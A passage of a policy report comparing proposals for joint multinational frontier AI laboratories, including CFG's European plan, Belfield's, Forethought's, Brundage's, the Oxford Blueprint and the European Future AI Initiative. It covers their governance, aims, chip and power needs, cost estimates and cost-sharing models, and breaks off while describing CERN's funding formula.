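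"Locked out" also makes the companies' position sound better than it was. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) describes them as "interested in collaborating", and many became suppliers. AMD helped pay for Lux and can use some of the time reserved for paying users. Nationality is not an absolute barrier for companies either. A later department partner list includes AVEVA, a British software company with a French owner.

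The United States has practical reasons to limit access. Genesis exists to make American science more productive, and its computing time is scarce. A call for projects in March 2026 drew more than 5,000 submissions, and the department had selected 278 projects by July. Giving time to foreign teams would leave less for American ones. The Genesis consortium also includes sites that make parts for nuclear weapons, and the platform will bring together large collections of government data.

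American officials have nevertheless become more open to allies. In April 2026 Gil said "a limited number of trusted partners" could join, according to Decode39's *Italy among the key players in the Genesis mission?*. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Public-Private Partnerships Team* lists international allies among the groups the team can help connect to Genesis. When Japan joined, Gil expected to announce more partners by the end of the year and said they would have to be strong allies capable of "world-class science".

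Japan's entry shows that Washington will share these machines with an ally that brings its own money and facilities. Australia and Britain could offer their strengths in quantum research, and Britain could also offer time on Isambard-AI. A civilian agreement like Japan's would be easier to reach than the one Sofi wants, because it could leave out secret military data.

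## Proposals for a joint frontier AI laboratory

A joint laboratory would put a large cluster, a research staff and the models they produce under one organization that answers to several states. This differs from swapping computing hours, which gives researchers a better choice of machines but doesn't give their governments a frontier model. People have proposed many forms of joint laboratory, usually under the name "CERN for AI". The closest existing project is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which seven European states launched in Paris on December 2, 2026.

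### What people mean by "CERN for AI"

CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve states founded it in 1954 because none of them could afford the largest particle accelerators alone. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, but each has one vote on the governing council. Germany, which pays about a fifth of the budget, has the same vote as Slovakia. The founding treaty rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results.

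The phrase "CERN for AI" has come to cover a research network, a public computing cluster and a set of subsidized data centers. The American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for an AI equivalent of CERN in 2017, and CLAIRE, a network of European researchers, took up the idea the following year. In 2023 LAION, a German non-profit that releases open AI datasets, petitioned for a public facility with about 100,000 AI chips to train open models. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen proposed pooling Europe's AI resources on CERN's example in 2024. In 2025 she also compared the AI gigafactories, which companies will mostly own, to CERN.

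Most of the confusion about proposals for a joint laboratory arises because they have three different aims. One is open science. A laboratory with this aim would study questions that companies neglect and publish its findings, and it could succeed without ever having the world's best model.

Another aim is to create a frontier developer whose models would be good enough for ministries and companies to choose over American or Chinese ones. It would need customers or a government willing to fund it through years of losses, and it would have to keep some of its methods secret.

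The most ambitious aim is a single safe project that replaces rival ones. In 2023 the British investor Ian Hogarth sketched this as an "island", a secure facility that would be the only place where governments allowed the most dangerous research. A paper by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis the same year proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, whose members would ban all other advanced AI development. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) Unlike the other two kinds of laboratory, such a project needs a law or treaty to stop its competitors.

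Pursuing all three goals at once is hard. Publishing everything helps competitors, and creating a new competitive developer increases the number of rival projects rather than reducing it.

### The Centre for Future Generations' European plan

The most detailed European design is *Building CERN for AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels. CFG published it a week after OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate in January 2025. The laboratory would study how to make general-purpose AI reliable and how to interpret its inner workings, then scale up promising methods into advanced systems. It would also develop applications for social problems and work on hardware.

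CFG wants the laboratory to be able to work on the world's most capable systems eventually, if not at the start, and to benefit Europe's economy and security from the first day. Under its plan, the laboratory would therefore start closer to open science and later operate more like a competitive developer, with security rules that tighten as its models improve.

Despite the name, the plan takes more of its research structure from ARPA than from CERN. Program managers at ARPA, the American defense research agency now called DARPA, choose an ambitious goal, pay outside teams to pursue it and can move the money if a team fails. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, recommended this model in his 2024 report on European competitiveness.

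ARPA-style programmes avoid hiring their own researchers so that they can keep drawing on different people elsewhere, but a frontier AI developer needs a permanent team that works closely together and guards its secrets. CFG therefore proposes two tracks. Programme directors would fund outside universities and companies on one, and in-house staff would work on the other, where sensitive work could be kept confidential. The plan would then have to specify which discoveries could pass from the closed track to the open one.

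The member states would hold ultimate control through a Member Representative Board. Two boards of independent experts would advise it, one on mission alignment (whether the work still served the laboratory's purpose) and the other on scaling and deployment. The first members would be EU and other European Economic Area countries, along with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Later members could join at different levels, so a country might take part in open research without access to sensitive technology.

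CFG prefers to make the laboratory a joint undertaking like EuroHPC, with the same legal basis, Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. This would avoid negotiating and ratifying a new treaty, and CFG thinks it could give the laboratory enough freedom to act like a start-up. The EU, the members and large private partners would fund the laboratory, which would also earn income by licensing technology and renting out computing capacity. CFG estimates that it would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years.

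CFG argues that money isn't everything in AI, citing mainly DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had just released a strong model with relatively few resources. DeepSeek relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and on giving the model more computing time to work out its answers. The example shows that a newcomer with good ideas can catch up quickly, but it is weaker evidence that one can stay near the front, because richer developers can adopt the same ideas and use more chips.

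### Plans led by the United States

A joint laboratory that included the United States would start with a great advantage, because most of the world's AI compute is already in that country. It would also need the US government to accept some limits on its freedom to act.

In 2025, AI governance researcher Haydn Belfield proposed a US-led public-private partnership with American allies to carry out frontier training runs in one very large project. The partnership is the last of four institutions in Belfield's plan. Governments would first regulate large training runs at home. An international agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would then check that their rules were adequate. Under a separate agreement, states without certified rules could not import advanced chips.

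The plan depends on the supply of chips, which would both make the laboratory possible and help enforce the limits on everyone else. A country that wanted to train or run advanced models would have to accept the rules to get chips. Belfield argues that an allied project would be more legitimate, more secure and less open to misuse than one run by a large technology company or a single state. The plan would also come closer than CFG's to the single safe project, because it includes restrictions on other developers. Belfield acknowledges that building all four institutions could take decades.

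Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to very advanced AI, uses Intelsat rather than CERN as its model for a joint AGI project. The United States and its partners created Intelsat in 1964 to own and run communications satellites. Forethought prefers this model because AGI, like satellite communications, would be a commercial and strategic technology as well as a scientific one. Under this model, a small group of states could start the project on temporary terms, admit others later and settle the permanent rules once they understood what the rules had to cover.

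Votes in Intelsat followed investment, which gives a large investor more security than CERN's equal votes. Suppose the United States held 50 of 100 votes in an AI project and five allies held ten each. If major decisions needed two-thirds of the votes, the United States could not pass one without at least two allies. The allies could not pass one without the United States, but any four of them could block it. If a simple majority were enough, the United States would need only one ally. The voting threshold would therefore matter to the allies almost as much as the size of their shares.

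In late 2024, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, proposed a broader collaboration. Many countries and companies would pool their resources in one civilian AI project, possibly spread over several sites, that would put safety and worldwide benefit ahead of winning a race. The project would absorb existing efforts, including private ones. It is therefore a version of the single safe project, but it relies on bringing developers together as well as restraining them.

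The plan calls for a civilian project, which could admit more countries than a military one. A military project would suit a close alliance that already shares secrets, but countries outside the alliance would have good reason to see it as a threat. Keeping the project civilian would be hard, because a model that can find weaknesses in software for a power company could do the same for an intelligence agency without retraining.

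All three plans need a reason for the United States to share control. Forethought argues that Intelsat served American interests better than acting alone would have, because partners brought money, markets and legitimacy. Allies could also bring Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory chips. But Japan and South Korea have already promised hundreds of billions of dollars for American projects without gaining a vote on which ones go ahead. The United States has less reason to offer allies board seats if it can get their money on those terms.

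### A laboratory for middle powers

If the United States will not share control, other countries could pool their resources without it. The *Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, from the University of Oxford, proposes that middle powers build advanced AI together instead of each running a smaller national program or buying everything from abroad. This project is closest to the competitive developer, because its members would want a real alternative to American and Chinese models.

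Choosing the members would be difficult. Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the larger EU states have the money and the researchers, but several of them also depend on American troops, intelligence and chips. A small group could agree faster and protect secrets more easily. A larger one would have more money and a bigger home market, but more governments would want to host the cluster.

Anton Leicht argued in *The Moonshot* (June 2026) that middle powers have to build on a massive scale to weaken American dominance. If Leicht is right, a joint laboratory with a modest cluster could do valuable science and still leave its members buying their most important models from American firms.

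| Proposal | Members | Who leads | Closest aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFG | European states, with Britain, Switzerland and Canada | Member states, advised by two expert boards | Open science first, frontier development later |
| Belfield | The United States and its allies | The United States, in partnership with companies | Competitive developer, with limits on others |
| Forethought | The United States and founding partners, with others joining later | Members, with votes weighted by investment | Competitive developer under shared control |
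| Brundage | Many countries and companies | A civilian international project | Single safe project |
| Oxford *Blueprint* | Middle powers | Members, without the United States or China | Competitive developer |

The cluster's location gets less attention than voting in these debates, though it may matter more in a crisis. The host state could use its police, courts and power grid to control the machines, whatever its share of the votes. Using several sites would reduce that advantage but make it harder to train one large model.

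### The European Future AI Initiative

EFAI was founded with fewer commitments than any of these plans and could start much sooner. The French presidency announced it in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The founders are Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, working with the European Commission. The announcement describes a public-private initiative that pools public computing capacity and private investment to create a laboratory.

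Governments provide time on machines they have already paid for, and private partners provide money. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026), the laboratory will be a non-profit, and private partners have announced commitments of €800 million over five years. Paperjam's *IA*, from Luxembourg, puts the private contributions at more than €800 million.

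Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports a higher headline figure of more than €1 billion in initial funding. It isn't clear how much of the difference is public cash and how much is the value of computing time.

Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) puts that computing time at 100 million GPU-hours a year. The figure may be unreliable because the article summarizes another outlet's report, and Le Fil IA, a French news site, publishes AI-written articles without a human reading them first.

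If the figure of 100 million GPU-hours a year is right, the laboratory would have the equivalent of about 11,400 chips running all year. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, five years of that would be worth $1.25 billion, or about €1.1 billion. With the €800 million from private partners, the total would be about €1.9 billion, well above the headline total. The founders may have valued the time below commercial rates, left some of it out, or planned to reach 100 million hours gradually.

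A hundred million GPU-hours a year is a lot for a research laboratory, nearly half of what Germany's JUPITER can provide, but it is less than one training run of a 2025 frontier model uses. If EFAI used its whole allowance to train one model, it would have nothing left for experiments. On chips like Nvidia's H100, matching the computing behind Grok 4 would still take about 17 months at full speed, or three and a half years at 40 percent of full speed.

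The hours might also be spread across several machines. Paperjam reports that the seven countries want to pool their supercomputers, and that each state's exact commitment is still undecided. Finland could give EFAI part of its own time on LUMI without anyone else's approval, but using the Union's share would need a decision by EuroHPC's board, and most of the states on that board haven't joined EFAI. In both cases, other researchers would lose the hours given to EFAI.

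The planned research suits computing spread across several countries better than copying the largest American models would. Le Fil IA describes an open laboratory that will study new AI architectures, or ways of building a model. One example is "world models", which learn to predict how their physical surroundings will change, such as what happens to a cup when a robot pushes it. Researchers can test many new designs in different countries, using a few hundred chips for each, and would need a very large cluster only for the designs that worked.

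MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* describes similar plans under the name European Frontier AI initiative. That non-profit laboratory would also work on reinforcement learning, robots and other physical systems, and AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own. The initiative may be an earlier version of EFAI, in which case the founders plan to work on more than world models.

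Private money matters more for staff than for machines. The €800 million comes to €160 million a year, which, if spent entirely on researchers, could employ 400 people at €400,000 each, including support. That would be a serious research team by European standards, provided the companies pay on time and salaries are high enough to keep researchers from leaving for American developers.

Telecompaper gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start, four to seven months after the launch. This is far quicker than building a gigafactory, and is possible only because most of the machines already exist. Piotr Sankowski, who heads the Polish research institute IDEAS, is a member of the laboratory's advisory committee, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

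Of the three aims, EFAI mainly serves open science. It is a non-profit, plans to work openly, and has chosen research where Europe might find something new without outspending anyone. Governments and journalists also describe it in more competitive terms. The official English title calls the research "sovereign", and Telecompaper describes a laboratory for frontier models that would reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* describes the same seven-country collaboration as a way to foster new European start-ups.

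Start-ups could link the two aims by turning the laboratory's published research into products. But a company in California could read the same papers and have far more chips with which to apply them. EFAI would keep some advantage, since its own researchers would understand the work first and know which experiments had failed. How long that advantage lasts depends on how quickly European companies can get money and computing time to build on the research.

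Other European efforts more closely resemble a competitive developer. At the same Paris summit, the French developer Mistral and the Dutch company ASML said they would develop computing capacity for advanced models. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced that the Commission and EuroHPC had opened a competition in February 2026 to fund one project that would train a frontier model. The winning team would be paid to build a particular model, whereas EFAI gives researchers several years to look for better ways to build models.

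EFAI's plans wouldn't make it the single safe project, because it doesn't restrict other laboratories or ask its members to give up their own.

### Where the comparison with CERN fails

CERN could share its results because few people could make money or weapons from them. A frontier AI model is valuable to companies, armies and intelligence services as soon as it works. A government that shares physics research with a neighbor may be much less willing to let that neighbor copy a model that can break into the government's own networks.

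The World Wide Web is the best-known exception at CERN. Tim Berners-Lee invented it there, and CERN gave the software away in 1993. The world benefited enormously, but the largest businesses built on the web were American. Supporters of open science count that as a success, though European leaders who want their own AI industry would see it as a warning.

CERN's equipment also stays competitive for much longer than an AI laboratory's would. CERN spent many years building its current accelerator, which has been running since 2008, and nobody else has a better one. Frontier AI chips become outdated within a few years, and private companies constantly buy new ones. An AI laboratory would also compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world, whereas CERN rarely competes with private companies for people who want to find new particles.

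CFG uses the comparison more narrowly. Its work on a European frontier AI initiative cites CERN's 24 member countries and researchers of more than 100 nationalities as a precedent for sharing resources in mixed teams. That is a fair lesson to take from CERN. CFG tries to deal with the parts that don't transfer through ARPA-style programs, private partners and licensing income. Forethought responds to the same objection by choosing a different precedent. EFAI is less exposed to the objection than the larger plans, at least while it does early research that it is willing to publish.

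### Whether governments can run a frontier developer

Frontier developers make expensive decisions quickly and abandon plans that aren't working, while governments have to justify spending to parliaments and auditors, and each wants some of the jobs in its own country. In 2005 France and Germany backed Quaero, a multimedia search project that the press treated as a European answer to Google. German partners left at the end of 2006 to pursue their own program, and Quaero never became a serious competitor to Google.

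CFG replies that the laboratory needs unusual freedom from the start, along with well-known scientific leaders, competitive pay and programme directors who can spend money without asking a committee of ministers. It considers a joint undertaking flexible enough for this. EuroHPC, which has the same legal form, has been slow to buy AI supercomputers, which casts doubt on that claim. A laboratory could buy computing time instead of building machines, but it would still have to hire people and agree on a budget under rules made for public bodies.

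Airbus is a more hopeful precedent. European governments supported it from the late 1960s, and despite their disputes over where to build the parts, it became a competitor to Boeing. But this took decades and a great deal of public money, and aircraft models stay on sale much longer than AI models.

Belfield's public-private partnership would leave more of the work to companies that already know how to do it. That would reduce the risk of bad public management, but the governments would depend on their partners for expertise, and a company that ran the training could be very hard to replace. EFAI's private backers raise a similar but smaller concern, since people who provide most of the cash usually expect some influence over the research.

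### Why members might leave

Members of a joint laboratory pay for it now and may get a useful model in several years. In the meantime, the United States can offer one of them an immediate benefit, such as easier access to chips, lower tariffs or a place in an American research program. Japan joined the Genesis Mission through its own agreement with the United States, and the UAE negotiated alone for its chips. Neither country was abandoning a joint project, but their deals show what the United States could offer a member of one.

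Each departure can also make leaving more tempting for the remaining members, because their contributions must rise to keep the same budget. If ten states each pay €1 billion a year and three leave, the other seven must each pay about €1.4 billion. The first state to leave may get the best terms because its departure does the most damage. A state might even join mainly to improve its bargaining position with Washington.

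The founders can discourage members from leaving. A laboratory could hold departing members to their earlier commitments, as EuroHPC does, or collect several years of contributions in advance. It could also give members early benefits, such as computing time and access to research models, so that they weren't waiting for one large result. Belfield's plan avoids much of the problem by including the United States, but it does not address what happens if the United States leaves.

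EFAI would lose less from a departure because each state mainly contributes time on machines it already controls, but this also makes it easy for a state to stop contributing. The seven states have not yet fixed their individual commitments, so they could still negotiate a penalty for leaving.

### One more competitor, or fewer

Safety researchers worry that developers racing each other will cut corners on testing and security. A laboratory built to catch up with OpenAI and Google would add another competitor, backed by governments. Its founders might find it especially hard to slow down after telling voters that national independence depended on the project.

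CFG replies that its laboratory would concentrate on AI that people can understand and control. Companies everywhere could use the results, so a European project might make American models safer too. This argument is most convincing for research on interpretability and testing. Once the laboratory starts scaling up its own frontier systems, it faces the pressures its critics describe.

A middle-power laboratory can't easily rival the best American models without adding to the race. If it nearly caught up, it would give its members real alternatives and the leaders a reason to hurry. A laboratory two years behind would hardly affect the leaders' decisions, but it would also give its members little independence.

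Brundage's plan is meant to reduce the number of competitors by bringing existing ones into the project. The leading companies would have to join, either voluntarily or because governments made them, and the plan would need a way to deal with competition from China. If the American companies joined and the Chinese ones did not, the race would continue between two larger projects. If neither group joined, the civilian project would add another competitor.

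### Research or treaty limits

If the main concern is dangerous AI, agreed limits may do more than any new laboratory. A treaty could require outside testing above a set capability level or forbid the riskiest training runs. It would not need a joint cluster, and it could cover countries that would never share a laboratory. Several of the plans partly reflect this argument. The Multinational AGI Consortium depends on a ban, and Belfield proposes the allied project alongside an inspection agency and an agreement on chips.

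The proposers can answer that limits are hard to negotiate without technical knowledge, because governments need people who have trained large models to judge whether a test is meaningful or a company's safety claim is true. CFG also argues that Europe will struggle to shape AI from outside the industry, even with strong laws. A laboratory could give a country expertise and something to offer in negotiations.

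A government could get much of that expertise more cheaply from a testing institute with good access to other people's models, but that access would depend on the companies or on Washington. Owning a laboratory is safer in that respect. Its value to a treaty would depend on whether members were willing to apply the treaty's limits to their own models, perhaps just as those models were becoming good enough to sell.

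## What a joint frontier cluster would need in chips, power, time and money

Published cost estimates for a joint frontier laboratory range from about €30 billion to $500 billion. Most of the difference comes from how many chips the laboratory would need, which depends on how it would use them.

### Four uses for the chips

Several allies together could afford the final training run, which is the part of the cost that people usually quote. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) starts from Epoch AI's figure of $480 million for the hardware and electricity behind Grok 4. It projects that if costs keep growing 2.4 times a year, as they have in the past, the leading run will cost $1.15 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028.

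Before the final training run, developers train many smaller models to test ideas. They also run AI agents internally to write code and carry out experiments. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) expects these agents to outnumber the people at frontier developers by 2027. Developers need additional chips to answer users' requests.

Together these other uses cost far more than the final run. According to Leicht, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent one cluster, xAI's Colossus. A month's rent would pay for two and a half training runs like Grok 4's. The few million dollars people often cite for a Chinese model's final run is therefore a poor guide to the cost of reaching the frontier.

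Sharing saves money mainly on development. Abecassis and colleagues point out that developing a model costs the same however many people use it, while the cost of running it rises with the number of users. Ten states could split a $6.6 billion training run, but each would still need chips to run the model for its own ministries and companies. A new laboratory would have few users at first, so Leicht budgets for less inference than an American developer needs. That saving would disappear once the models were good enough for members to rely on.

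### Two budgets more than ten times apart

CFG's estimate of €30 billion to €35 billion over three years comes from an earlier paper, *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, and reflects conditions in 2024. *CERN for AI* proposed that the laboratory's computing infrastructure match that of the leading companies by 2026, and estimated that this would take 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each containing two AI chips. Leicht assumes that a middle-power project would need about as much compute as one major American developer has already scheduled.

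| | CFG | Leicht |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Three years | Four years |
| AI chips | 400,000 | 3 million |
| Power | 470 megawatts, before cooling | 5–6 gigawatts |
| Chips, networks and data centers | €24.5 billion ($28 billion) | $275–300 billion |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | $65 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion | $13 billion, including grid upgrades and new generation |
| Renting compute during construction | Not included | $25 billion |
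| Buying existing AI companies | Not included | $25 billion |
| Access to other developers' AI agents | Not included | $3 billion |
| Keeping voters and industry on board | Not included | $80 billion |
| Other operating costs | €1 billion | Not listed |
| Total | €31.5 billion ($36 billion) | About $500 billion |

Leicht's project has seven and a half times as many chips, each costing about a third more, so its hardware costs ten times as much. The higher price per chip allows for inexperience at building data centers and for buying chips in a crowded market.

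The rest of the gap comes mostly from staff pay and costs that CFG leaves out. Both plans employ roughly 3,000 people, but CFG allows €500,000 a year for each, while Leicht's budget works out to about $5 million. American developers pay partly in shares that may become very valuable. A public project would have to offer cash instead and compensate recruits for the shares they gave up by leaving. Leicht also budgets $80 billion, more than twice CFG's entire budget, to keep the project popular through measures such as cheaper electricity and payments to host regions.

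The two plans also have different aims. Juijn and colleagues advise Europe against trying to beat American companies using the same methods. Their proposed laboratory would run three to ten programs on neglected approaches, such as AI with mathematically proven safety limits. Leicht calls such research a long shot and wants to use the only approach that has produced frontier models so far.

CFG's target has also moved since 2024. Its 400,000 chips would equal about a million H100s, and Google alone owned some 5 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. The budget was already large by European standards. *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment*, which CFG published under its earlier name, International Center for Future Generations, compares it to a third of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research fund. Spent over three years, that sum would come to almost four-fifths of Horizon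 Europe's annual spending on all subjects.

Both budgets can be compared with recent projects. At the Abu Dhabi price, 400,000 chips would cost about $30 billion, close to CFG's figure. However, they would need around 800 megawatts, while CFG's estimate comes to about 590 megawatts including cooling. Leicht's hardware would cost about $210 billion at the Abu Dhabi price, so Leicht's estimate includes a generous margin.

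Leicht's energy budget looks too small. At the price CFG assumes, the $3 billion for running costs would buy about nine months of electricity at full load. The $10 billion for grids and generation is less than half the cost of the 6.5-gigawatt gas plant that South Korea is funding in Texas. Correcting both would add perhaps $20 billion, only 4% of the $500 billion budget. Leicht says the figures could be substantially wrong but should be the right order of magnitude.

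### Whether existing and planned machines could be enough

The Oxford *Blueprint* is more optimistic than either budget because it addresses an easier question. Abecassis and colleagues ask whether the machines that middle powers have, plan or could soon build would be enough to produce frontier models. They think this is likely for the next few years, but say that keeping up afterward would probably take much more investment. They do not count the chips needed to serve users.

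Their case depended heavily on computers that hadn't been built yet. They counted 79,000 H100 equivalents in large clusters across the G7 countries other than the United States in October 2025, compared with 1.08 million in the United States. Two months later, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, alone had about 250,000.

The *Blueprint* expected most of the missing capacity to come from five EU gigafactories by 2027 and from Alice Recoque, a French supercomputer due in 2026. EuroHPC JU now expects Alice Recoque in 2027, and the gigafactories are due in mid-2028 at the earliest. The prediction could still come true, but a delay of a year or more matters a great deal because the leading training runs grow fivefold in that time.

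The cost projections may also be too low. Abecassis and colleagues expect the hardware for a leading cluster to cost $20.6 billion in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE, due the same year, will cost $37.9 billion. Even if a fifth of that is spent on buildings and power equipment, the hardware would cost about $30 billion. The *Blueprint* notes that Anthropic's chief executive expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, several times its own figure for that year.

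### Turning GPU-hours into chips

Le Fil IA puts EFAI's computing capacity at 100 million GPU-hours a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so

100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400 chips

running without pause. Real machines stop for maintenance and wait between jobs. If the chips were busy 80 percent of the time, EFAI would need about 14,300 of them.

A gigafactory would have at least 100,000 chips and be about four times as powerful as the EU's current AI data centers (McNeil 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). The table compares these machines with Abilene and the two budgets above. It assumes that EFAI uses chips like the H100, that all other chips are two and a half times as fast, and that training runs at 40 percent of peak speed.

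| Machine or plan | AI chips | GPU-hours a year | Time to repeat Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFAI, as reported | 11,400 | 100 million | 3.5 years |
| One gigafactory | 100,000 | 876 million | 2 months |
| Abilene, December 2025 | About 100,000 | 876 million | 2 months |
| Abilene at a full gigawatt | About 500,000 | 4.4 billion | 11 days |
| CFG's plan | 400,000 | 3.5 billion | 2 weeks |
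| Leicht's plan | 3 million | 26 billion | 2 days |

The times in the last two rows are too short because both plans spread their chips over several sites. CFG would allow up to five campuses, with 80,000 chips at each if all five were used.

The Abilene figure for December 2025 comes from Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The record for computing capacity at one site has been doubling every seven months. If that pace continues, a leading American cluster in late 2026 might have the equivalent of roughly 330,000 such chips. It would then have about thirty times as many chips as EFAI and about seventy times the computing power.

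Grok 4 is also a 2025 model, and if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the leading run of mid-2028 will be about 125 times as large as Grok 4's. A gigafactory opening then would need almost twenty years to complete it, and Leicht's 3 million chips would need eight months. Growth might slow as costs rise, but even a run a tenth of that size would occupy the gigafactory for two years. A single gigafactory would therefore be much better suited to research and running models than to frontier training. If growth does continue at the same rate, 3 million chips would not be excessive for a cluster meant to train frontier models.

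### What a year's delay costs

A coalition with enough money would still have to find sites with power. The best published comparison of countries is a financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, which estimates the value of the same 100-megawatt data center in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, Britain and the United States.

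For each country, the model compares the cost of equipment, construction, electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes over twelve years with revenue from renting out Nvidia GB200 chips. The chips initially rent for $10 per chip-hour and are in use 70 percent of the time. The model assumes that rental prices fall as newer chips appear and that the owner replaces the hardware every four years. It also includes the value of the business at the end of the twelve years, calculated as eight times its average annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation.

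If future money is discounted at 6 percent a year after inflation, an American site is worth about $10 billion, and each year of delay costs about $550 million. Most of that loss comes from the discount rate, since receiving $10 billion a year late costs $566 million.

Speed matters more than many of the costs governments worry about. Doubling the price of electricity would cost an American site $441 million, which is less than a year's delay would cost. McNeil reports that electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China. If the effect is proportional, tripling the price would cost about $880 million, as much as a 19-month delay. Expensive power is a real handicap for Europe, but a site with cheap power could easily be worse if it had to wait a long time for a grid connection.

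Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical project takes 22 months to start operating in the UAE, before any delays from the war with Iran, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Each figure averages the time for a site that waits for the grid and one that starts with its own gas generators. In the United States, the grid site takes 30 months and the gas site 18. They allow another year to reach full power, so a German site announced in January 2027 would open in mid-2030 and be complete in mid-2031.

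On-site gas is becoming a less reliable way to get power quickly. Large turbines take two to three years or more to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, is sold out through 2028. Gas generators also work better for a few hundred megawatts than for several gigawatts. Leicht's project would need at least 5 gigawatts, more than London uses on average.

A joint project would therefore benefit from starting in the countries that build fastest. Finland and Canada rank just behind the UAE and the United States in the model. Leicht suggests combining hosts that can start quickly with hosts that have room for very large sites, and adding a few more for political reasons. The sites chosen for political reasons could be expensive if they are slow to build. At Carnegie's rate, a year's delay across 5.5 gigawatts would cost about $30 billion.

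Leicht hopes to have a frontier model within about two years of launch, about when a quickly built American site would open. The project would therefore have to rent chips and take over public supercomputers from researchers while it built its own data centers. The $25 billion set aside for this would rent a cluster like Colossus for 20 months. Renting a full cluster of 400,000 chips at $10 an hour would cost $35 billion a year, close to CFG's budget for all three years, although a long contract would lower the price.

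### How far to trust the model

The build times are judgments based on a few projects. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have moderate-to-low confidence in their estimates for countries other than the United States, and their figure for India's grid relies heavily on two sites built by one company. They count from when a company announces a project or begins construction, so their estimates leave out any earlier time spent finding land and getting permits. Loughton's long wait for power shows how much one site can differ from the average.

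The model also assumes that a data center earns the same revenue everywhere. Rental prices for an older generation of chips were within 10 percent of one another in most countries the researchers checked, but 23 percent higher in South Korea. The model discounts money year by year, so a short delay can appear to raise a project's value by pushing the chip purchases into the next year. The ranking of countries is more reliable than the dollar figures.

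The larger problem for a joint laboratory is that the model measures profit. It describes a site owned by a big technology company with cheap capital, and its 100 megawatts are no longer enough for frontier training. Opening late loses a company some revenue, but a laboratory trying to catch up would also fall further behind, because the leading training run would grow about elevenfold during the 18 months that separate a German site from an American one. Delay could cost such a project much more than $550 million per 100 megawatts.

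### Staying a few months behind

A cheaper option is to become a fast follower, a developer that stays a few months behind the leaders and lets them pay for failed experiments. Followers can learn from published research, hire people from the leading companies, and train their own models on the outputs of better ones (distillation).

The best evidence comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues reported that some of these models nearly matched the leading closed models in certain abilities after three months. Open models in general were more than six months behind.

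The same researchers expected the gap to grow as governments restricted dangerous models and AI sped up research at the leading companies. Developers may also have better unreleased models, which comparisons of public models leave out.

A follower a few months behind the leaders would still need an enormous cluster if it simply repeated their work. With fivefold annual growth, the leading run of three months ago used about two-thirds as much compute as today's, and the one from six months ago used a little under half. The follower has to save money by learning from the leaders, which requires seeing what they have done.

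Leicht thinks this makes a follower a poor choice for a large joint project. The essay appeared just after the US government forced the withdrawal of Fable 5, then the leading frontier model. If Washington keeps the best models from its allies, a follower can't study or distill them, and its own model won't make up for losing access. If the allies can still buy the best models, they would do better to import them and spend the money on using them well.

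That argument works best if allies either always have access or never do. But they might have it most of the time and lose it for a few weeks or months during a dispute. A hospital or tax office could keep working with a six-month-old model, though a team defending government networks against the newest AI might not be able to. Leicht accepts that followers weaken American leverage and are useful where the best model isn't necessary. Leicht thinks governments should encourage them through ordinary economic policy, but not build a $500 billion project around one.

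Abecassis and colleagues also argue against planning to follow the leaders, because a follower needs constant subsidies while the leaders earn money to pay for their next models. But unlike Leicht, they think a joint project that aimed for the frontier and missed would still leave its members with skilled researchers, useful data and more bargaining power. Juijn and colleagues add that the members could rent out the chips. According to Carnegie's model, this could recover much of the money if demand stayed high and the chips were not too old.

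Governments can get some of the protection of a follower without training anything, by downloading the best open model and keeping enough chips to run it. The main drawback is that many open models come from Chinese developers, and a defense ministry may not trust them. Some licenses also restrict how a model can be used. Meta's license for its Llama models, for example, rules out most military uses. An allied follower would be most valuable for work that governments won't give to a Chinese model and that has to continue if an American company cuts them off.

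## How the bill could be divided

States that want a joint cluster have to agree on who pays before they can order any chips. Four large science and space projects divide their costs in different ways. CERN charges members by national income, and the ITER fusion project fixes each member's share in advance. The European Space Agency (ESA) lets members choose most of what they pay for, and the partners in the International Space Station cover part of their share by providing services.

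### National income at CERN

CERN has the simplest formula:

payment = CERN's budget × (member's national income ÷ all members' national income)

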